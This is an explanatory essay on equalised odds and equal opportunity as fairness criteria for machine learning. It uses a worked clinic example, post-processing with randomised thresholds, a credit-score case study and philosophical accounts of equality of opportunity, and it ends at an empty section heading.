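# Equality of opportunity as a fairness criterion for supervised learning, and its ethical limits in clinical prediction

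## Risk scores, thresholds and errors in two groups of patients

In machine learning, equality of opportunity is a criterion for deciding whether a predictive model discriminates between groups of people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in two forms in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalised odds requires a model to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity, the weaker form, requires only that the model identify the same share of the people who have the outcome in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro worked with credit scores, but the criterion is now discussed in medicine too. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) include both forms in a glossary for healthcare professionals in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*. Developers who follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline should address fairness whenever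 they present a new clinical model.

### From past records to a decision

In supervised learning, an algorithm uses many past cases to derive a rule, called a model, that predicts an outcome from a person's features, such as age, blood pressure or an X-ray image. Each case pairs these features with a label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict and later test it against.

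Clinical models often produce a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates a patient's probability of the outcome. To act on the score, a clinic sets a threshold and flags patients who score above it for treatment or follow-up. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of treating a healthy person against the harm of missing a sick one. Their example is surgery for ovarian tumours, where a common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and so treats the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Doctors do not all agree on that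 ratio, and discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%.

### The clinic

Suppose a clinic screens for a disease with a model that gives every patient a risk score of either 0.6 or 0.1. The clinic treats everyone who scores above 0.3, so it accepts up to seven needless treatments for every three needed ones. It serves two groups of 1,000 patients each, which differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which predictors are checked for discrimination. A definitive test later records who was ill at the time of screening, and we assume for now that this record is correct.

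Each patient falls into one of four categories. A true positive is an ill patient whom the clinic flags, and a false positive is a well patient whom it flags. A false negative is an ill patient whom it does not flag, and a true negative is a well patient whom it does not flag.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 0.6 | 200, of whom 120 ill | 100, of whom 60 ill |
| Patients with a score of 0.1 | 800, of whom 80 ill | 900, of whom 90 ill |
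| True positives | 120 | 60 |
| False positives | 80 | 40 |
| False negatives | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives | 720 | 810 |
| Base rate | 20% (200 of 1,000) | 15% (150 of 1,000) |
| Positive predictive value | 60% (120 of 200) | 60% (60 of 100) |
| True positive rate | 60% (120 of 200) | 40% (60 of 150) |
| False positive rate | 10% (80 of 800) | 4.7% (40 of 850) |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which here is the disease. It is somewhat higher in group 1.

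The score is calibrated within groups, which means that in each group, a fraction p of the people given a score of p have the outcome. In both groups, 60% of patients with a score of 0.6 are ill, as are 10% of those with a score of 0.1. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is also the same in both groups, so a doctor can put a flagged patient's chance of being ill at 60%, whichever group the patient belongs to.

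The comparison changes when patients are grouped by whether they actually have the outcome. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the outcome whom the clinic flags. It is 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2, so an ill member of group 2 is more likely to go untreated than treated. The false positive rate, or one minus specificity, is the share of people without the outcome whom the clinic flags. Group 1 does worse on this measure, at 10% compared with 4.7% in group 2. Chakradeo and colleagues explain that when a model predicts diabetes, false negatives are people who miss out on preventive care, while false positives use up resources and can accustom clinicians to ignoring alarms.

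Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the clinic classifies correctly, is a poor guide to these errors. Accuracy is 84% in group 1 and 87% in group 2, even though the clinic misses a larger share of the ill patients in group 2. This can happen because most patients are well, so a clinic that flagged nobody would still classify 80% of group 1 and 85% of group 2 correctly.

The rates also depend on the threshold. Lowering it flags more ill patients but also more well ones. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The clinic's score has only two possible values, so each group's curve has a single point between its ends. At that point, group 1 has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60%, while group 2 has rates of 4.7% and 40%. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability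 that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting as half. A score no better than guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The clinic's score has an AUC of 0.75 in group 1 and 0.68 in group 2. It separates ill patients from well ones less accurately in group 2, where 90 of the 150 ill patients have the lower score.

Ill patients' chance of treatment differs by 20 percentage points between the two groups, even though the clinic applies the same threshold to everybody and a given score means the same thing in both groups. Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether this is unfair to group 2, because that depends on whether fairness is judged by ill patients' chance of treatment or by how scores are used.

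### Ignoring the protected attribute

The simplest remedy is to withhold the protected attribute from the model, which Hardt and colleagues call "fairness through unawareness". In the clinic this might achieve nothing, because a model that never received the patients' group could produce every figure in the table, and the threshold is already the same for everyone. Hardt and colleagues found a similar problem in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among borrowers who would have repaid, black borrowers were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian borrowers when one cut-off applied to all races.

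Unawareness also rarely removes the information it is meant to remove, because other features encode the attribute. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on statistical fairness criteria, explains that many features correlate slightly with sex or race, and that together they can identify a person's group rather well even though each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose that the average of some bell-shaped feature differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. Guessing a person's group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time, and guessing from 100 independent features of the same kind is right 84% of the time. A model trained without the attribute can learn nearly the same rule from the remaining features as one trained with it.

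Clinical data contain many such redundant encodings. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients from American hospitals on age, gender, admission diagnosis and severity of illness. They then trained models to predict recorded race or ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best model reached an AUC of 0.74. Part of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen levels through the skin and gives readings that are affected by skin colour. The AUC was 0.72 with pulse oximeter readings and 0.60 with readings from an arterial line.

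Images carry the same kind of information. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes standard deep learning models trained to predict race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, although human experts know of no visible sign of race in such images. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for demographic information in stained tissue slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. Averaged over organs, the AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. Prediction of race was modest on average and varied widely by organ, with an AUC of 0.79 in skin but 0.53 in the pancreas, barely better than guessing.

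These results show that the information is available, but, as Chen and colleagues themselves caution, not that any particular diagnostic model relies on it. Availability is enough for the case against unawareness, because a developer who has deleted the attribute cannot assume that its influence is gone. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier chest X-ray research, that even removing demographic information from a model's internal representations does not guarantee fair behaviour.

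Ignoring group membership can itself cause errors. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a society in which one group steers its most talented students into engineering and the other steers them into finance. A recruiter who doesn't know this and looks for talent among finance and economics students will choose the wrong members of the first group. Because a student's field of study indicates talent differently in the two groups, the recruiter must know which group a candidate belongs to in order to interpret it correctly.

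### Demographic parity

The other established idea was to look at the decisions. Demographic parity requires a clinic to flag the same share of each group, whatever the patients' outcomes. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for a flagged patient and A for the group, the requirement is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

The clinic fails this test, since it flags 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

One attraction of demographic parity is that it removes the problem of redundant encodings, because under parity, knowing that someone was flagged reveals nothing about their group. Another is that it needs no outcome labels. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out that reliable outcome data are often scarce. They call the measure "Statistical-Parity" and describe how it, or an equivalent, is used in current Dutch practice.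 For instance, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for such a comparison between groups when an organisation uses profiling to preselect people for closer investigation.

Hardt and colleagues nevertheless raise two objections to parity. The first is that it permits careless selection in one group. If the clinic still treats the 200 high scorers in group 1 but picks 200 members of group 2 by lottery, it treats 20% of each group, so parity holds. But in group 1 it treats 120 ill people and 80 well ones, while in group 2 it can expect to treat 30 ill people and 170 well ones. This can happen unintentionally, because a model with little training data from group 2 may select from that group almost at random.

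The harm can continue after the decision. Dwork and colleagues describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which an organisation selects unqualified members of a group, then cites their poor results to justify excluding the group. In the clinic, a later audit would show that 15% of the treated patients in group 2 had been ill, compared with 60% in group 1, and an administrator might conclude that treating group 2 wastes money.

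The difficulty remains even if the clinic selects patients carefully rather than by lottery. To raise group 2 to 20%, it must add 100 low-scoring patients, of whom about 10 will be ill and 90 well. That means nine needless treatments for each needed one, whereas the clinic's own threshold allows seven for every three. If it lowers group 1 to 10% instead, it leaves another 60 ill people untreated.

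The second objection is that when base rates differ, demographic parity forces errors on a clinic that would otherwise make none. A test that never errs would flag the 200 ill patients in group 1 and the 150 in group 2, or 20% and 15%, which violates parity. To comply, the clinic could treat 50 well people in group 2, leave 50 ill people in group 1 untreated, or combine the two. The losses from parity can also be large when scores are imperfect. In their credit data, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender with a single cut-off for all races would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, and a lender bound by demographic parity 69.8%.

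Equalizing some rates between groups can also shift the inequality to another rate. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants from two age groups, where 33% of the older group and 10% of the younger group repay on time. The bank selects 30% of each group and finds 70% of the reliable payers in each, but to do so it must wrongly select 26% of the unreliable applicants in the younger group, compared with 10% in the older group.

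The strength of the second objection depends on the label. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, since it represents the actual outcome. This is persuasive when a definitive test has established who is ill, but much less so when the recorded outcome results from unequal treatment, so they advise close scrutiny of how the outcome is defined and collected. If the label is sound, their alternative is to compare people with the same outcome across groups, the ill with the ill and the well with the well. A perfect test always meets this criterion because it flags all of the ill and none of the well in every group. The clinic's present score does not meet it, because it flags 60% of ill patients in one group against 40% in the other, and 10% of well patients against 4.7%.

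## Equalised odds and equal opportunity: definition and method

Let Y be the label, with Y = 1 for an ill patient and Y = 0 for a well one. As before, Ŷ = 1 means that the clinic flags the patient, and A is the patient's group. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as conditional independence: a predictor satisfies it when Ŷ and A are independent given Y. Once we know whether a patient is ill, learning their group tells us nothing more about whether the clinic flagged them. Because Y and Ŷ each take only two values here, the definition amounts to two equations:

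Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2).

The top line equates the true positive rates and the bottom line the false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the top line.

Unlike demographic parity, both criteria let the clinic flag different shares of the two groups. If the true positive rate is t and the false positive rate is f in both groups, the clinic flags 0.20t + 0.80f of group 1 and 0.15t + 0.85f of group 2. The shares differ by 0.05(t − f), entirely because the base rates differ. A perfect test, with t = 1 and f = 0, flags five percentage points more of group 1 and still satisfies both criteria, because whether it flags a patient depends only on the outcome.

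Some useless predictors also satisfy equalised odds. A clinic that treats nobody has true and false positive rates of zero in both groups, and one that treats 30% of all patients by lottery has rates of 30% in both. Because the criterion is easy to meet, the practical task is to find the least harmful rule that meets it.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity for cases where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. The criterion requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, and it places no constraint on decisions about people who would default. In the clinic, Y = 1 is a disease rather than an advantage, but ill patients are the ones who benefit from being flagged, so the criterion protects them as it protects people who would repay. *Classification* warns that models of loan risk often treat default as the positive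 outcome instead, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative and frequently causes confusion.

### Checking the criterion from data

Both criteria are oblivious, meaning they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, label and protected attribute. For two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, eight numbers describe that distribution: the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in each group. With these numbers, an auditor can check a proprietary model without seeing its features or code. The drawback is that two models with the same eight numbers always both pass or both fail, even though Hardt and colleagues prove that such models can differ in ways that seem to matter for fairness.

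Hardt and colleagues assume that the auditor knows these numbers exactly. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, drop that assumption and show that no finite sample can establish exact equality. Even within the sample, matching the rates may be impossible. If one group contains two ill patients and the other three, the true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1.

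They therefore measure the size of the violation. A predictor is α-discriminatory if neither the true positive rates nor the false positive rates differ by more than α. The clinic's gaps are 20 and 5.3 percentage points, so its α is 0.2. To tell a predictor with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, with probability of error below δ, it is enough to have

n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² · P)

patients, where P is the share of all patients in the smallest combination of group and outcome. In the clinic this is the ill members of group 2, who make up 7.5% of patients. For a gap of 0.2 and a 5% chance of error, the formula asks for about 34,500 patients. That guarantee is very cautious. If we treat the clinic's 2,000 patients as a random sample, the gap in true positive rates is already almost four standard errors from zero. But the formula correctly identifies the bottleneck, which is the number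 of ill people in the smaller or healthier group rather than the size of the whole dataset.

### When a score meets equalised odds

The definition extends to a risk score R, which satisfies equalised odds when R and A are independent given Y. Ill patients must then have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so must well patients. The ROC curves express the same condition. For each group a and threshold t, let

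C_a(t) = (Pr(R > t | Y = 0, A = a), Pr(R > t | Y = 1, A = a)),

the false and true positive rates at that threshold. The score meets equalised odds exactly when C₁(t) = C₂(t) for every t. Any single threshold then gives a decision that meets the criterion too.

Two groups can have the same ROC curve even when a score violates equalised odds. Suppose a score meets equalised odds until a software fault adds 0.1 to every score in group 2. Both groups still have the same curve, but the point that group 1 reaches at a threshold of 0.3 is now the point that group 2 reaches at 0.4. A common threshold therefore violates equalised odds, while thresholds of 0.3 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2 restore it. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" rather than "identical".

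The clinic's curves differ between the two groups. With a fixed threshold for each group, the clinic can treat nobody, only the high scorers, or everybody in that group. Treating only the high scorers in both groups gives the groups different rates, so the only pairs of fixed thresholds that equalise the odds are those that treat everyone or no one.

### Adjusting a yes-or-no prediction

Hardt and colleagues solve this problem by post-processing, which means changing a finished model's outputs or thresholds without retraining it. They consider every "derived" predictor, a rule that uses only the original prediction and the patient's group, and may include randomness. Building the rule requires outcome data, but applying it to a new patient does not.

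Such a rule has very little to decide. In each group, it needs a probability p of treating a flagged patient and a probability q of treating an unflagged one. At present p = 1 and q = 0 in both groups. In general, group 1 will have

true positive rate = 0.6p + 0.4q

false positive rate = 0.1p + 0.9q,

because the original model flags 60% of its ill patients and 10% of its well ones. If we plot the false positive rate across the page and the true positive rate up it, the points that group 1 can reach fill a parallelogram. One corner is (0, 0), where the clinic treats nobody, and the opposite corner is (1, 1), where it treats everybody. The present rule sits at (0.1, 0.6), and its reverse, treating only unflagged patients, at (0.9, 0.4). Group 2 has a parallelogram of its own, with the present rule at (0.047, 0.4) and the reverse at (0.953, 0.6).

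Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the groups' parallelograms overlap. Equal opportunity requires only that their points be at the same height.

To choose among the permitted points, the clinic needs a loss, a number for how bad each kind of error is. Its threshold of 0.3 implies a loss of 7 for missing an ill patient and 3 for treating a well patient needlessly. The expected loss and all the constraints are linear in the four probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, a standard kind that software solves quickly. When a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, so a case this small can be worked by hand.

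The clinic has 350 ill patients and 1,650 well ones. If both groups have false positive rate f and true positive rate t, the expected loss is

3 × 1,650f + 7 × 350(1 − t).

Lower f and higher t are both better, so only the upper-left edge of the overlap matters. The edge follows group 1's line, t = 6f, from (0, 0) until it meets the line from group 2's present position to (1, 1), which is t = (10 + 17f)/27. It then follows that second line to (1, 1). The lines meet where 162f = 10 + 17f, so f = 2/29, or 6.9%, and t = 12/29, or 41.4%.

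At the edge's three corners, the loss is 2,450 if the clinic treats nobody, 4,950 if it treats everybody and about 1,778 at the crossing point, so the crossing point gives the lowest loss possible under equalised odds. The clinic's present rule violates the criterion and has a loss of 1,550.

To reach the crossing point in group 1, the clinic sets p = 20/29 and q = 0. It treats about 138 of the 200 high scorers, chosen by lottery, and no low scorers. In group 2 it sets p = 1 and q = 2/87, so it treats all 100 high scorers and about 21 of the 900 low scorers, again chosen by lottery. The expected results, in whole patients, are as follows.

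| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers treated | 138 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Low scorers treated | 0 of 800 | 21 of 900 |
| Ill patients treated | 83 of 200 | 62 of 150 |
| Well patients treated | 55 of 800 | 59 of 850 |
| True positive rate | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| False positive rate | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The rates are now equal. Most of the change is in group 1, where the clinic previously treated 120 ill patients, compared with 60 in group 2.

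### Adjusting a score with many values

A score that takes many values offers more choice than a yes-or-no prediction. Each threshold gives a point on a group's ROC curve, and choosing randomly between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between theirs, depending on the probabilities used. *Classification* illustrates this with the two extreme rules. If a clinic picks "treat everyone" with probability p and "treat no one" otherwise, its true and false positive rates are both p, so varying p traces the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). By mixing other pairs of thresholds, the clinic can reach any point between the diagonal and the ROC curve, as well as points above the curve where it dips inward.

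To equalise the odds, the clinic looks for a point that lies in this region for every group. For any sensible loss, the best such point is on the upper-left boundary of the overlap between the groups' regions. At each false positive rate, the height of that boundary is the height of the lowest group's curve, once any dents in the curves are filled in. The group for which the score predicts worst therefore sets the limit for everyone, and that group can differ along the boundary. In the clinic, group 1 has the lower curve up to a false positive rate of 2/29, and group 2 does after that.

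This is also why equalised odds may need randomised thresholds. Suppose the chosen point lies on group 2's curve but below group 1's. The clinic can reach it for group 2 with an ordinary threshold. For group 1, every ordinary threshold gives a point on the curve, so to reach the chosen point below it, the clinic has to make its decisions worse by adding chance. It treats everyone above an upper threshold and no one below a lower one, and patients in between enter a lottery with a fixed probability of treatment. The clinic can avoid lotteries only if the curves cross at the point it wants.

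Equal opportunity is less demanding because it allows the groups' false positive rates to differ. If each group's ROC curve is continuous, it passes through every true positive rate from 0 to 1, so each group has an ordinary threshold that exactly achieves whatever common rate the clinic chooses. The clinic then has to choose only the target rate, and Hardt and colleagues show that a simple numerical search finds the best one. But the clinic's own score has just two values, so its true positive rate jumps from 0 to 60% in group 1 and from 0 to 40% in group 2. With this score, even equal opportunity would need a lottery.

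### Lotteries in practice

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes randomised post-processing as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates. The open-source library Fairlearn includes it as ThresholdOptimizer. According to its user guide, an exact match between groups typically requires randomising between two thresholds.

A lottery can treat individuals inconsistently. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, using American credit scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In their solution, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one who scores 25. An applicant's chance also depends on race. Some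 black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant is offered. Likewise, in the clinic's solution, a patient with a score of 0.6 has a 69% chance of treatment in group 1 but is certain of it in group 2.

Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with one that rises smoothly with the score. This removes the sudden jumps and favours people with higher scores, while still equalising the groups' error rates. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the same regions under the ROC curves but choose the mixture of thresholds that changes the fewest of the original decisions. Their method also handles several approximate fairness constraints at once.

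Tolerating a small gap between the groups' error rates can also reduce the role of chance. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show that finding the best rule with a gap of at most r in each error rate is again a linear program. In one of their examples, a tolerance of five percentage points removes the need for a lottery. The clinic's score is too coarse for that tolerance to remove the lottery, but the adjustment would be smaller. The clinic would treat 150 of the 200 high scorers in group 1 instead of 138 and keep its present rule for group 2, and the loss would be 1,700 rather than 1,778.

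Randomisation also makes software harder to audit. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that ThresholdOptimizer gave different outputs on otherwise identical runs until he fixed the seed of its random number generator. He tested the tool in eight evaluations, including one on health care data. The adjustment reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the groups' shares of positive predictions initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they differed by less than 5 points. The numbers are small, and the five failures in the first set reversed when Narla excluded very small groups or fitted the thresholds on separate data. Still, the results give developers some reason to measure the gap before trying to correct it, and to avoid fitting the thresholds on the data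 that trained the model.

### Why the best fair rule can start from an ordinary score

Hardt and colleagues prove that, in one important case, building fairness into training from the start does no better than post-processing, even though post-processing looks cruder.

The case is that of a perfect risk score, which they call the Bayes optimal regressor. For each patient it gives the true probability of the outcome given everything in the data:

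R* = Pr(Y = 1 | X, A),

where X stands for the patient's features. Such a score can still make many errors, because the features may not settle who is ill, but it uses all the information they contain. The theorem holds that the best possible predictor satisfying equalised odds, out of all those that use X and A, can be derived from R* and A alone. The same is true of equal opportunity and every other oblivious criterion.

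The proof works by imitation. Suppose a rival hospital has the best fair rule, which uses every feature of a patient, while our clinic sees only the patient's group and true risk, R*. When a patient from group 2 with a risk of 0.3 arrives, the clinic randomly draws the features of someone else from group 2 with a risk of 0.3 and applies the rival's rule to those. This may change the decision for that patient. But among people with the same group and true risk, the features give no further information about who is ill, because R* already accounts for it. The drawn features therefore produce the same joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and groups as the real ones. The clinic's rule has the same error rates and expected loss as the rival's, so it is equally fair by any oblivious standard.

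Nobody has a perfect score, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the damage from an imperfect one. They measure the distance between a real score R and the ideal R* by

d(R, R*) = max |Pr(R > t | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(R* > t | A = a, Y = y)|,

where the maximum runs over all groups, outcomes and thresholds. If no error costs more than 1, some equalised-odds predictor derived from R has an expected loss within 2√2 · d(R, R*) of the best possible. A distance of 0.01, for instance, costs at most 28 additional errors per 1,000 patients.

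At any threshold, the two scores' false positive rates differ by at most d, and so do their true positive rates. By Pythagoras, each point on the ideal ROC curve has a neighbour on the real curve within √2 · d. The best fair point therefore has a neighbour in each group's real region, but these neighbours may differ, and equalised odds requires a single point in both regions. A line from (0, 0) to the neighbour with the higher false positive rate crosses a line from the other neighbour to (1, 1). Each line stays inside its own group's region, so the crossing point belongs to both. Hardt and colleagues show that this point is within 2d of the ideal point, and since the loss changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, the bound follows.

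Both results compare the adjusted predictor with other fair predictors. They do not imply that it is accurate or that it performs nearly as well as the unadjusted model. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

### When the starting model is not optimal

The theorem depends on what the developer supplies for adjustment. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which post-processing fails badly. Suppose that half of all people have an outcome, group membership agrees with it 95% of the time, and a test result agrees with it 90% of the time. Suppose also that, given the outcome, the test result is independent of the group. A model trained to output only yes or no, with as few errors as possible, will ignore the test and predict from group membership alone, because group membership matches the outcome more often.

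This model flags everyone in one group and no one in the other. Post-processing can therefore use only a person's group, so it can equalise the odds only by giving everyone the same probability of being flagged, which is wrong half the time. Predicting from the test result alone also satisfies equalised odds but is wrong only 10% of the time.

The example does not contradict the theorem, because the yes-or-no output discards information that the correction needs and a full risk score would keep. In the group where the outcome is common, the true risk is about 0.99 after a positive test and 0.68 after a negative one. In the other group, it is about 0.32 and 0.01. A threshold between the two values in each group recovers the test result exactly. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) makes a similar distinction: post-processing can always attain equalised odds, but the guarantee of optimal performance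 applies when it starts from the Bayes optimal score.

Keeping the score is not always enough. In another of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, the developer trains a score but restricts it to a linear formula with very few features. If the formula can use only one feature, training selects group membership and again drops the test. With the same percentages, the corrected predictor has a mean squared error of 0.25, the same as guessing, while a fair formula of the same kind achieves 0.09. Such restrictions are common because every real model has a limited form and limited data. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should consider fairness during training and then correct any remaining unfairness, though they also prove that finding the best fair classifier this way is computationally intractable in general.

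Cruz and Hardt, the latter a co-author of the original proposal, trained 11,000 models on data from the American Community Survey and a survey of medical expenditure. They compared post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's decision thresholds, with five methods that alter the training data or the training itself. Earlier comparisons had often required exact equality from post-processing while allowing the other methods some disparity, or had used underlying models of different quality for different methods. Cruz and Hardt compared all methods at the same level of disparity. On every dataset, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat the alternatives, within the margin of error.

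Cruz and Hardt conclude that Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not arise in these data, possibly because modern methods come close to the optimal score on tables of ordinary variables. This is encouraging for clinical models built on similar tables of variables such as age, diagnoses and laboratory values. It is weaker evidence for models that use X-rays or free text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test.

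### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on a sample of credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the people in the sample fall into four racial groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. The label records whether a person defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the following 18 to 24 months. Here a positive decision is a loan, and a true positive is a loan to someone who does not default.

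A score of 620 was a common cut-off for loans at the best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default on any account. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender who breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, lending to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would not have defaulted. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies.

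| Policy | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's threshold is the score at which 82% of its members do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Each group's threshold gives non-defaulters the same chance of a loan | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two thresholds per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
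| Demographic parity | Each group's threshold gives the same share of the group a loan | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs, while equalised odds costs 19.8%. The difference arises because the score predicts default most accurately for white borrowers, as the ROC curves show. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that accuracy to turn away white defaulters, but equalised odds requires it to classify every group as poorly as the one for which the score works worst. The lender therefore lends more cautiously, and non-defaulters in all four groups find it slightly harder to get a loan.

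Black non-defaulters are at a disadvantage under both a race-blind cut-off and the profit-maximising rule, while demographic parity reverses the disadvantage. Within each race, the equal-opportunity threshold lies between the profit-maximising and demographic-parity thresholds.

These percentages are for a hypothetical lender. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the label because such defaults are more frequent and so make the contrast between the two criteria clearer. The chance of default on an individual new loan at the same cut-off was only about 2%. They also assumed that the lender knows each group's distribution of scores and defaults exactly. They regard the lost profit as partly a merit of the criterion, since the lender bears the loss and can recover some of it by predicting better.

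## Does the criterion deserve the name "equality of opportunity"?

Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity as a criterion and cite a White House report that recommended "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring. Political philosophers were using the term "equality of opportunity" long before, and they disagree about what it means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, the various versions share the idea that only some factors may legitimately affect who succeeds, but differ over which ones.

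### What philosophers mean by the phrase

Formal equality of opportunity applies when people are selected for positions. No law may bar anyone from applying, and selectors may not consider race, sex or family connections. A fuller version, "careers open to talents", also requires selectors to choose the best-qualified applicant.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society to show how little open competition can achieve. Its prestigious warrior class once recruited only from rich families. After a reform, anyone may compete on physical strength, but the rich still win every place because the poor are too undernourished to be strong. Strength is a relevant qualification for a warrior, yet a poor child has no real prospect of winning.

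John Rawls answered that complaint with his principle of fair equality of opportunity. It keeps careers open to talents and also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social class. A society would pursue this largely through education and the distribution of income, long before anyone applies for a job. Rawls still allowed more talented people to have better prospects.

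Luck egalitarians object to that too, because they regard natural talent as a matter of luck, like having rich parents. They hold that only people's own responsible choices should leave them better or worse off than others. The economist John Roemer made this view precise. He sorts people into "types" that share the same circumstances (factors beyond their control) and attributes the remaining differences to effort. In his account, people who exert equal effort should do equally well, whatever their type. Because circumstances also influence how hard people try, Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their own type.

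*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between Rawls's and Roemer's principles with four job applicants. Years of education represent effort, and gender is the circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under Rawls's principle, as economists formalise it, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. Under Roemer's, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their gender.

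### Effort, circumstance and benefit in a predictive model

Let c stand for a person's circumstances, e for their effort and u for the benefit they receive. F(u | c, e) is the distribution of benefits among people who share the same c and e. The economists' version of Rawls's principle requires

F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

for any two sets of circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e. Roemer's version replaces e with a person's rank within their type. "Effort" here means everything for which a person is morally accountable, and in the Rawlsian version it includes talent.

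Heidari and colleagues apply these formulas to predictive models. They treat the protected attribute, and any other feature for which people are not accountable, as circumstance. They treat what a person deserves, D, as effort. The benefit is U = A − D, where A is what the person receives. To obtain equalised odds, they set A = Ŷ and D = Y. In lending, A = 1 if a person gets a loan, and D = 1 if they would repay it.

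Among people who would repay, U is 0 for those who get a loan and −1 for those the lender refuses. The Rawlsian formula requires the same proportions of 0s and −1s in every group, which means equal true positive rates. Among people who would default, U is 1 for those who get a loan and 0 for the rest, so the formula also requires equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

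Other choices of D and A produce other criteria. Equal predictive values, in the last row, means that flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome whatever their group, and that the same is true of unflagged people.

| Criterion | What a person deserves (D) | What a person receives (A) | Philosophical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction, Ŷ | Rawlsian |
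| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error, (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | The label, Y | The prediction, Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal predictive values | The prediction, Ŷ | The label, Y | Luck egalitarian |

Anyone who defends equal true positive rates as equality of opportunity in this sense must therefore make three substantial assumptions: that people with the same label are equally deserving, that their circumstances have not affected what they deserve, and that a positive decision is worth the same to each of them. If they require only equal opportunity rather than equalised odds, they must also hold that unequal treatment of people who would default matters much less or not at all.

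### Are people with the same label equally deserving?

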